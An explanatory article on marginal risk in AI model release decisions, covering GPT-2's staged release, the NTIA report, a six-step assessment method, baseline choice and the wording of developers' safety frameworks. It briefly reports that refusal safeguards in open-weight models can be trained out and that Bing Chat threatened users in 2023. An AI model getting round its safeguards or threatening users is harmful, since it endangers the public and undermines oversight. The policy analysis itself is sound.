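# Marginal risk in language model release decisions

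## What marginal risk means and where the idea came from

Marginal risk is the risk with a model released minus the risk in a stated baseline without it. AI developers, governments and researchers use it to judge whether releasing a model would make the world more dangerous. The baseline is a state of the world, real or imagined. It may include only search engines and textbooks, or it may also include the language models (programs that produce text after learning from large amounts of it) that other developers have already released. A US government agency built its 2024 advice on downloadable AI models around this measure, and several leading developers have written it into their safety policies.

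As a formula:

marginal risk = R(world with the release) − R(baseline)

R stands for risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Marginal risk is easy to confuse with absolute risk, which is the whole risk a model poses with no baseline subtracted, and with total risk, which is the risk from all available AI models together.

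Phishing, the use of fake emails or websites to trick people into revealing passwords and other sensitive data, shows how much the three can differ. People wrote phishing emails long before language models existed. Suppose, with invented figures, that phishing costs a country $100 million a year, and that the cost rises to $104 million after the release of a new model. Emails written with the new model account for $30 million of that, and emails written with older models for another $20 million. The absolute risk from the new model is therefore $30 million a year, and the total risk is $50 million. The marginal risk is only $4 million, because most of the criminals who used the new model would otherwise have used an older one or written the emails themselves.

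Marginal risk depends on both the cost after release and the baseline, so a figure means little unless the baseline is stated. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors point out in Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a summary of their longer paper, that email providers already scan messages and senders' network traffic for phishing. If the providers tighten their filters after the release and hold the yearly cost to $101 million, the same model's marginal risk drops to $1 million. It could even be negative if the model helps people who build filters more than people who write phishing emails. If the filters stay the same but the baseline is an earlier year, when no criminal had AI and phishing cost $85 million, the marginal risk becomes $19 million, some of which comes from earlier models.

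### Releases that a developer can and cannot undo

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters that developers set by training it on examples. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through its service, where it can monitor, restrict or stop that use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can then download, run and modify the model.

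Only a hosted release is reversible. A website that distributes weights can take them down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, describes open release as one-directional, because a developer can release a hosted model's weights later but cannot withdraw them afterwards. A developer that shuts down a hosted service still cannot take back what users have learned from it, and thieves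 who copied the weights would have much the same freedom as people who download an open-weight model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of that sort.

The same difference affects safeguards, the measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering misuse, limiting access and protecting the weights. Most of these work only while the developer controls the service. After an open release, only the safeguards trained into the model remain, and users can often train them out. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. They therefore advise developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it after modification, which raises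 the first term in the formula. Users also find prompts that get around a hosted model's refusals, but its developer can fix the fault for every user at once.

Developers tie safeguards to capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger protection is necessary. They set these out in safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted thirteen organisations with such a framework by October 2025. A threshold can be based on what a model can do, or on uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with a comparison group's tools. Under its framework, Amazon assesses whether a model gives material uplift beyond publicly available research and existing tools. A model could therefore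 be able to explain something dangerous and still fall below the threshold if the explanation is already public.

### From GPT-2 to the safety reports

Safety engineers have long judged new systems by comparison with what already exists. European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the state of the art, and Williams and colleagues note that the nuclear industry also uses marginal risk. Release decisions became a public issue for language models in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model over concerns about malicious applications.

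OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a 124-million-parameter version in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained that the delay gave OpenAI time to study each version before it released a larger one. They worried about fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. For comparing two models' potential for misuse, they named as a key consideration the time and expertise someone needs to produce text of a given quality "with the aid of a model versus without it". This is a simple form of the marginal-risk comparison, though they offered it as a guide to future analysis and did not run the experiment.

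OpenAI did have some looser evidence. It monitored online forums and found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing so. It added that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. Its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by the different versions. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, according to OpenAI's announcement of the final release. The 774-million version was already public by November 2019, so the increase that mattered for the decision to publish the full model was the last one, 0.19 points. But credibility is a poor measure of harm, and a survey of readers cannot show what a determined propagandist would do with the text.

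The baseline also changed while OpenAI deliberated. Students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. A student in Munich also replicated it but decided not to publish. By August, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI had spoken with five organisations that had reproduced the model. Other groups released larger models before November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide.

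The question returned on a larger scale in 2023, when companies were publishing the weights of far more capable models, such as Meta's Llama 2. That October, MIT researchers published a study of what a malicious user could learn from open models about making pandemic pathogens. They concluded that the world had to avoid the spread of model weights, but they had not checked what the same user could find on the internet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors, treated this omission as a mistake to avoid and proposed a six-step method for assessing the risk an open model adds.

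President Biden had meanwhile ordered the NTIA to report on models with widely available weights. In response to its request for public comment, organisations as different as Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, endorsed an analysis of marginal risk. The NTIA's July 2024 report adopted this approach with a strict definition, under which a risk is marginal only if it meets all three of the following conditions. Open-weight models must pose more of it than hosted models of the same class. Large general-purpose models must pose more of it than smaller models and other technologies, such as search engines. Future open-weight models must add to the risk from those already available.

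Under these conditions, if a hosted model and an open-weight model help phishers equally, the help does not count as marginal risk, however much worse phishing has become since both appeared. This comparison suited the NTIA, which was considering whether the government should restrict open weights specifically. A developer deciding whether to release a model in any form needs a different baseline, a world without that model. The NTIA also conceded that most research covers models that are already out, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. On the evidence it had, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models and impose no restrictions for the time being.

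Six months later, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported a "high-level consensus" that assessments of openness should look at marginal risk. It defined this as how far a given risk would rise or fall if a developer published a model's weights, compared with the risks that closed models and other technologies already pose. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues broadened the definition to the extent to which deploying or releasing any model "counterfactually increases risk" beyond what existing models and technologies already pose. The term came from the debate about open weights, but it now covers hosted models as well. Tse and colleagues propose that developers compare each open release with existing tools and hosted models, and scale the scrutiny to the result. They also observe that most current evaluations still lack such a systematic comparison.

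### Why the test appeals to its users

Part of the test's appeal is fairness. A regulator who applies it does not blame a model for what a library already offers, or impose much stricter rules on open models than on other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The NTIA gave this as its reason for adopting the approach, but warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

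Marginal risk is also more practical to assess than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the absolute risk of a catastrophe is hard to quantify because such events are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little data. To calculate the chance that someone uses a model to cause a pandemic, an assessor would have to estimate how many people want to, how many of them have the laboratory skills and how often the police would catch them in time. To assess marginal risk, the assessor can hold those factors fixed, give two similar groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and measure the difference in their performance.

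The measured gap is a difference in performance on a task, whereas marginal risk is a difference in risk. If a model doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, it adds one in a million when the original chance was one in a million, but one in a thousand when the original chance was one in a thousand. An assessor who wants the marginal risk of a catastrophe therefore still needs some idea of how likely the catastrophe was without the model. This problem mostly goes away when the measured uplift is close to zero, which may be one reason the test has been most persuasive when used to argue that a release adds little risk.

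The formula leaves two questions open. The first is what to compare the release with. The baseline could be human performance without AI, the technology of an earlier year, the developer's previous model or a competitor's current one, and Kapoor and Bommasani's paper also allows for hypothetical baselines. The second is what happens when developers apply the test repeatedly. Earlier open-weight models stay available after a new one is released, whereas a new railway signalling system usually replaces the old one. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases over successive releases can compound into a substantial increase in total risk, even if each looked acceptable when its developer assessed it. In the phishing example, if ten successive releases each add $4 million to the yearly cost left by the one before, the yearly cost rises by $40 million in total, though no single assessment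 would show an increase of more than $4 million.

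## The six-step assessment of an open model's added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out six steps for deciding what belongs in each of the two terms of the marginal risk formula. The assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors adapted the steps from threat modelling, the computer security practice of listing who might attack a system, how they would do it and what stands in their way. They tried the method on automated searches for security flaws in software and on faked sexual images of real people made without their consent. They called both analyses preliminary, and each ends in a judgement rather than a number.

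### From the threat to the verdict

The assessor first describes the threat: the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that person is and what resources they have. In the software example, lone hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers use automatic tools to find flaws faster. In the image example, the perpetrators are usually individuals or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and they target both people they know and public figures. The description has to be narrow enough to check, but researchers who start from "cybersecurity" often lump flaw-finding together with writing malware, which needs its own analysis.

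The assessor then asks how much of this harm already happens without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. They also need only one flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop for years, and they used a single Telegram bot, which ran on older face-swapping techniques, to make more than 100,000. This step supplies most of the baseline. It fails when the assessor gives a few alarming examples without estimating their scale, because there is then no amount of existing harm to subtract when calculating the added risk.

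Existing defences belong in the baseline too. Software companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, run flaw-finding tools on their own code and pay outsiders who report bugs. Defences against fake images are more limited. The software that makes them runs on ordinary computers and has spread too widely to control, so defence depends mostly on the platforms where people post the images. A nonprofit called StopNCII coordinates removals among these platforms. A list of defences is of little use until someone checks how well each one works.

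Next, the assessor looks for evidence that open models add risk beyond that of older tools and hosted models. For software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether open models powered them. Hosted models did not look clearly safer either, since a request to find a bug may come from the program's owner or from an attacker. Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 the same faulty code, and both found the flaw.

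The evidence on images was much stronger. Users can retrain an open image model to depict a particular person, and once they share the result, a novice can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Developers can enforce limits on such requests when they host the model, but users of an open model can easily get around those limits. Several incidents had already hurt real people. The usual mistake at this step is to show what a model can do without comparing it with anything else.

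The assessor next estimates how far defenders can reduce the added risk. Researchers have used language models to extend OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and Google has used them to explain suspicious files in its malware scanner, VirusTotal. Image models are harder to defend against because they run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Platforms can remove models tailored for abuse and the abusive images themselves, but perpetrators can move to anonymous or encrypted channels. These estimates are forecasts, and an assessor can easily overestimate how much defences will help, since a defence only lowers the risk for people who install it, and a hospital that runs ten-year-old software may never do so.

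Finally, the assessor writes down the uncertainties and assumptions behind the verdict. The software analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best flaw-finding tools, that they will invest in using them, and that better models will not shift the balance between attack and defence. The image analysis depends on fewer assumptions, because existing models will remain in circulation whatever safeguards future ones have. Without this step, readers cannot tell when a verdict no longer holds.

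Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but considerable risk in fake sexual imagery, where they thought good defences would be hard to build. The method can therefore produce results unfavourable to open models. As they acknowledge, it cannot determine alone whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risk against the benefits of openness or consider the downsides of withholding the model. It also covers only threats that someone has thought of, and they left out scenarios in which AI systems seize control, which they called speculative.

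### Seven earlier studies

The authors also used the six steps to grade earlier research. They chose one study, published between 2019 and 2023, for each of seven kinds of misuse linked to open models. They judged six of the seven studies incomplete.

| Misuse | What the study did | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing | Explained how low-skilled attackers could leave the writing to a model | How well email and operating-system filters work; its own assumptions |
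| Malware | Described the danger in broad terms | Who the attackers are; how common such attacks already are; any comparison with the internet or hosted models |
| Disinformation | Showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write | Whether the propaganda works; what it costs to distribute |
| Biological weapons | Explained how untrained people might obtain pandemic pathogens | Any comparison with the internet; controls on materials and DNA synthesisers |
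| Voice-cloning fraud | Identified the likely attackers and the effect of different release choices | Direct comparison with hosted models; how well defences work |
| Fake sexual images of adults | Linked the growth of "undressing" services to open models | Comparison with Photoshop or hosted models; existing defences |
| Child sexual abuse images | Covered all six steps | None |

Most of the studies described the threat clearly. They fell short mainly on the comparison, and four of the seven did not state their assumptions. The study of child abuse images is a good example of how to do the assessment. Its researchers found that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, so the starting level was low. They traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and reviewed the available defences and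 their weaknesses. They also identified harms beyond the images, such as the extra work for investigators who have to pick out the real children.

The six-out-of-seven result can't be used to estimate how often research in this field falls short, because the authors chose the studies themselves, did not require them to contain a comparison, and graded them against a standard that did not exist when the studies appeared. They stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. They claimed that these studies could not show, on their own, that open models increase the risk to society.

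The grading also explains why some disputes made no progress. In their post about the paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe the argument that followed the MIT study of open models and pandemic pathogens. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, and at OpenAI then tested whether people with a language model found more information than people with only the internet, and neither team found a significant difference. All three results can be true, because the MIT team examined the threat and the other two examined the added risk.

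Even so, part of the disagreement remains. The MIT team warned of a future in which "highly capable" AI helps people cause mass harm. That claim is about later models, so it belongs under assumptions, and a null result with the models of 2023 cannot refute it.

### When nobody has found added risk

"No evidence of added risk" can mean that researchers looked carefully and found little, or that nobody made the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor puts the chance that a release adds serious risk at 20%, and that studies never report a risk that doesn't exist. If studies would detect a real risk 90% of the time, the absence of such a finding lowers the chance to about 2%. If they would detect it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%, so the absence of a finding gives the assessor almost no information.

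Open models are closer to the second case than hosted ones, because their developers cannot monitor for misuse. The finding on software flaws rests partly on the fact that the authors knew of no successful misuse, but they also could not tell what the dark-web tools were built on. The finding depends more on their argument that defenders can use the same models.

Deliberate comparisons are also less precise than they look. In August 2025 OpenAI judged that its open-weight model gpt-oss added little biological or cyber risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, describes the estimate as noisy. How gpt-oss ranked against other models and human experts varied from test to test, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The researchers had trained gpt-oss further to bring out its harmful abilities, but could not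 do the same for every model they compared it with. The scores also did not account for how easily a model can be modified, which might matter to an attacker.

The inference also grows weaker with time, and Kapoor and colleagues warned against treating minimal marginal risk today as proof that it will stay minimal. Their finding on software flaws is the most outdated, since it concerned models of the Llama 2 generation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open models only six to twelve months behind the leading hosted ones. The 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues is therefore no longer good evidence that open models add little to the risk of hacking. Some open developers have also become more careful. Z.AI cited dual-use risks, meaning that the same abilities serve attackers and defenders, when it released GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues,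 some of whom work at Z.AI, the company let vetted security partners evaluate the model first and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This gives defenders a head start, which the 2024 paper had assumed they would have.

The null results on biological weapons are also out of date. They came from 2023 models, and by mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had both raised their ratings of the biological risk from their newest models. The finding on fake sexual images has held up, because nobody can withdraw the models that people used to make them. The broader complaint about the research also still holds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with hosted ones, and cites the 2024 paper on this point.

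### Who bears the burden of proof

If the evidence is missing, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wants lawmakers to wait. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that they should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. Those rules already apply to AI, he wrote, and some past attempts to go further, such as putting backdoors into encryption, failed and may have weakened security. He noted that many people had thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with minimal effect on security threats. He also saw a downside to caution, since AI was already producing safer cars and better medical diagnoses. In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, a16z similarly says that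 any new law should be evidence-based and define the marginal risks clearly.

Casado defines marginal risk differently from Kapoor and Bommasani, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. A model that doubled the losses from phishing would add a great deal of risk if we subtract the existing risk, as they do, but arguably none by his definition, because phishing is not new. At an event that Fortune (2024) covered, Casado said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should not drive the conversation, although he had been driving it in the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed.

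He claimed the support of leading academics, but in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* those academics, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), demanded a "high evidentiary standard" only for "highly committal policy", because major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They made research on marginal risk one of their milestones. They also called for more transparency, suggested a registry of capable models and wanted early-warning systems soon, because much riskier models were likely to appear in the near future.

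Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote Casado's rule among several calls to wait for evidence. They first object that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its assistant Bing Chat had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and the industry that regulation would affect pays for much of the research. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence.

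Casper and colleagues base their main argument on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (as a ban on a food ingredient does), and process regulation, which governs how they go about it (as a requirement for nutrition labels does). Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces the missing information. They list 15 such process measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

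The tobacco comparison shows that people can abuse a call for evidence, not that Casado or the academics are doing so. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the seventeen academics had not disclosed their industry ties. That is a fair complaint, but it does not answer the academics' argument. Process rules can also be more burdensome than the label analogy suggests. One of the 15 measures would have developers monitor and report on how people use their models after release. Kapoor and colleagues had already warned that open developers have little ability to monitor use, so a rule that applies equally to everyone could still push developers towards hosted release.

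A more serious problem with Casado's rule is that nobody can withdraw published weights, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad law, though it may be slow to do so and the lost innovation may not come back. Casper and colleagues also note that any forecast of future marginal risk will be speculative to some degree, so a lawmaker who insists on understanding the risk first could wait indefinitely. It makes more sense to match the standard of proof to the type of rule, requiring little for a duty to document and a good deal for a ban on publishing weights. Casper's group and the academics they criticise are fairly close on this, since both would apply the strict standard to the more drastic measures, while Casado is further from either.

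The academics also proposed a blueprint for acting before harm occurs. It would match possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific ability, to policy responses agreed in advance. A writer at the news site Transformer noted that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that AI safety researchers had been promoting, under which a developer must have certain safeguards in place if its model reaches a certain capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports the same approach by counting modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened. Regulators would have to decide in advance how dangerous an ability must be to trigger the response, and whether to judge it against a world without AI or against the models that people can already download.

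## Choosing the baseline

Assessors can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about its marginal risk, because they subtract different baselines. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a new model, and its assessors have estimated how often serious attempts at one harmful task succeed with various tools. With search engines and textbooks but no AI, 1% of attempts succeed. The rate is 2.8% with the developer's previous model, whose weights are already public, 3.0% with the best open-weight model from any other developer, and 3.3% with the new model. A rival company's hosted model gives 1.5% with its safeguards on, the only form in which the public can use it, and 3.4% with them off. The figures for the open-weight models assume that attackers have trained the safeguards out.

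| Baseline | Success rate in the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks, no AI | 1.0% | 2.3 points |
| The developer's previous model | 2.8% | 0.5 points |
| The best open-weight model | 3.0% | 0.3 points |
| The rival's hosted model, safeguards off | 3.4% | −0.1 points |
| The rival's hosted model, safeguards on | 1.5% | 1.8 points |

If people make 1,000 attempts a year, all with the new model, 33 succeed. Depending on the baseline, the developer could truthfully report that the model adds 23, 18, 5 or 3 successes, or that it is slightly less useful to attackers than its rival's model. The spread widens if the assessors report ratios, since the new model more than triples the success rate of people who have only search engines but raises the rate of people with the best open-weight model by just a tenth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024)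 advises against ratios because the same percentage increase means far more deaths from a common cause than from a rare one.

### What each comparison is good for

Comparing the new model with search engines and textbooks measures how much AI has changed the danger of a task. The resulting 2.3 points include everything earlier models had already made possible, so they are a poor guide to what cancelling the release would achieve. Attackers would use the best open-weight model instead, and up to 30 attempts in 1,000 would still succeed.

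"Unaided people" can mean two things. In an experiment, it could mean a control group with no tools, but real attackers have the internet, so the result would exaggerate the risk from almost any model. More often, assessors compare the model's own answers with people's, which Williams and colleagues call a human baseline. Suppose virologists answer 40% of a set of laboratory questions correctly and a model answers 60%. The model might be able to stand in for an expert adviser. But the assessor still doesn't know how much more often attackers succeed with such an adviser, which is the number used in the marginal-risk formula.

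Other assessors use the technology of a fixed year as the baseline. If the AI models of 2023 were useless for the task in the example, the baseline could be the same 1.0%. If they helped a little and raised the rate to 1.2%, the new model adds 2.1 points. A fixed year is useful for following a trend, because the assessor subtracts the same baseline from every new model's rate.

The developer's previous model allows the cleanest measurement, because the developer can run identical tests on both models and switch off both sets of safeguards. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK AI Security Institute, which compared an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a hosted model from Anthropic, with the earlier version. This comparison shows whether anything has changed since the last assessment, so it is a good way to decide when to carry out a new one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible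 Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, the company publishes a separate risk analysis when it deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than all the models whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. But a small increase over the previous model is only reassuring if the previous model was safe enough, which the 0.5-point increase in the example does not show.

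For a developer about to publish weights, the best existing open-weight model is a more realistic baseline. Nobody can withdraw it, so attackers will have access to it whatever the developer decides. The comparison assumes that attackers know about it and can run it.

A rival's hosted model is harder to use as a baseline because it has two success rates, one with safeguards on and one with them off. Outsiders can test the public service, which gives 1.5%, but usually only the rival can test the model with its safeguards off, so everyone else has to rely on what the rival publishes. As long as the safeguards hold, the right baseline is 1.5%, because attackers can get the 3.4% rate only by breaking the safeguards or stealing the weights. The new model then adds 1.8 points. A developer that instead used the 3.4% figure from the rival's safety documents might wrongly conclude that its own release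 adds nothing.

The figure of minus 0.1 is misleading even if attackers can get the rival's model without its safeguards, because publishing a slightly worse model does not take the better one away. People who know which is better will keep using it, so the new model adds roughly nothing for them. It could still add something if it is better at one part of the task. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that people can do more harm with a combination of models than with any one of them.

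A negative marginal risk makes sense when a new system replaces an old one. Suppose clerks at a hospital sort referral letters by urgency and miss 2% of the urgent ones, while a model would miss 1.5%. If the model replaces the clerks, the hospital would miss fewer urgent letters. The baseline here is the existing process, including its errors. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MARIA*, a method from Australia's national science agency, that organisations often cannot measure either system against known right answers. Outcomes may arrive late or never, checking them is expensive, and people may assume that a long-standing process is safe. The hospital may never have counted the letters its clerks missed, so it would have a measured error rate for the model but not for the clerks.

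### Baselines with and without modern AI

Most arguments about releases depend on whether the baseline includes modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) named the two options. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the example, the new model adds 2.3 percentage points to a pre-AI baseline of 1.0%, but 0.3 points to a post-AI baseline of 3.0%. A baseline built on the developer's previous model fits neither definition, because that model is modern AI but not the most useful one an attacker could get.

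Chen and Alaga reviewed the safety frameworks that developers had adopted and found that the frameworks did not consistently specify which baseline they used. This makes a claim of low marginal risk hard to interpret. In the example, a developer that reports "only 0.3 points" could mean that AI has barely changed the danger of the task, or that AI has tripled it and other models already accounted for most of the increase. Chen and Alaga asked developers to state which baseline they use. They also worried about a shift towards post-AI baselines, under which each model can look safe while the total risk grows.

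Developers see the same choice, but give more attention to its disadvantages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes how the members of this industry body, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, choose between "static historical standards" and "marginal risk assessments". A developer that uses a static standard sets its threshold at one point in time, say 2023, and never adjusts it. A static standard is clear and consistent, but it could put the developer at a disadvantage if its rivals have weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A developer that compares its model with what is possible today can respond to those changes. The Forum accepts that risk may then gradually increase, and that one irresponsible release could move the baseline for everyone. It leaves the choice open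 and suggests that the industry agree on a common practice.

The Forum adds to the confusion by using "marginal risk" only for comparisons with the present. Under the more common definition, a difference from a stated baseline, a comparison with 2023 also gives a marginal risk. Anthropic's definition is narrower still. In its policy, a marginal risk analysis is an argument that its own systems' risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", so a claim of low marginal risk in this sense always takes the presence of other AI systems as given.

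The choice of baseline also matters more for some dangers than for others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* separates risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that it creates, such as AI systems acting against human control. Subtracting a pre-AI baseline from the risk of cyberattacks removes the large amount of hacking that would happen anyway. Without AI, the risk of loss of control is zero, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk. Only a post-AI baseline, which includes other developers' dangerous systems, can make that marginal risk look small.

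Even a developer that openly chooses a post-AI baseline has to decide whose models belong in it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* found it unclear whether a company should count its own earlier models or only those of its competitors. A developer that counts its own models can use each release to justify the next. Suppose the developer in the example had itself published the 3.0% model, and no other company had published one that helps with the task. If the baseline includes the developer's own models, the new release adds 0.3 points. If it doesn't, the best remaining tool is the rival's hosted service at 1.5%, and the release adds 1.8 points.

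These questions were still open in April 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use a mix of baselines, including human performance, and contrasts this with traditional risk management, in which risk managers estimate the risk from a hazard before safeguards (inherent risk) and after them (residual risk), then compare the result with a level they have decided to tolerate. Neither estimate depends on what competitors have released, and a developer can use both alongside a marginal-risk estimate.

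### The wording in four safety frameworks

The wording of a developer's safety framework determines whether its assessors would report something like 2.3 points or 0.3. None of the four frameworks below states its threshold as a number of points, but the wording still shows which baseline each developer has in mind.

Anthropic specifies a baseline year for only one threshold. In the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as having access only to the best AI models of 2023. A new model could therefore cross the threshold even if similar models released after 2023 were already public.

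The footnote begins with "e.g.", so 2023 is an example, and Anthropic could choose a different comparison. The policy's threshold for known, "non-novel" weapons refers to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but does not specify what to compare that help with. The 2026 policy is less definite than the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 description of Anthropic's approach, which said that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed risk before safeguards. The Forum did not limit this description to one threshold.

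Meta has changed its wording the most. The 2025 edition of its *Frontier AI Framework* based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a sequence of events that could end in catastrophe. According to the framework's glossary, which Williams and colleagues quote, a model reached the critical threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta would stop development at that threshold if it could not reduce the risk.

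Read literally, this definition exempts any model with one close equivalent. Suppose that nobody can carry out a certain attack without AI, and that two companies have each published a model that makes it possible. If either company withdrew its model, attackers would use the other's, and the attack would still occur. Neither model is therefore critical, although the attack was impossible before the companies published them. The definition would have covered the first model when it was released, but not any equivalent model released later. Once a second model was out, even the first company could have reassessed its own model and found that it no longer qualified.

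Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition, and there is no evidence that Meta ever used it to excuse a model in this way. The flaw is familiar in law, where the usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even if he had never worked at that mine. Some courts abandon the but-for test in such cases and hold every owner liable.

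In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new main standard is "substantially contribute to", which the framework defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A model can be a material factor even if another would have worked equally well, so the new wording removes most of the problem. "Uniquely enable" remains in one part of the critical threshold, which covers deployments whose risk Meta cannot reduce, but the new glossary omits the sentence about "this particular model".

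Meta also relaxed the consequences of crossing a threshold. The instruction for a model at the high threshold used to be "Do not release", but Meta can now deploy one once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. At the critical threshold, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations". Meta announced the change in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling the new framework "more rigorous". That is a fair description of the new baseline, since a model no longer has to be irreplaceable to count as dangerous, but a more doubtful one of the rules for handling dangerous models.

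The new framework also contains more than one baseline. Meta uses a pre-AI baseline to decide which outcomes qualify for its list. Each must be "net new", meaning that nobody could currently achieve it, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools but no general-purpose AI. The Forum had reported in 2025 that Meta counted other frontier models among the existing tools, and the new framework does not include this difference in its list of key changes. Meta's definition of an uplift study, however, uses a post-AI baseline, since the control group has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

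The two baselines could lead to opposite conclusions. In the example, if Meta's control group used the best open-weight model, the study would find that the new model adds about 0.3 points. An assessor might reasonably decide that such a model is not a material factor, and the design of the experiment would then in effect restore the exemption for models with an equivalent. Meta's framework partly limits this risk because it also applies to any model that is probably at least as advanced as one Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Meta would therefore have to assess a second dangerous model, but it could still reach a different verdict on it.

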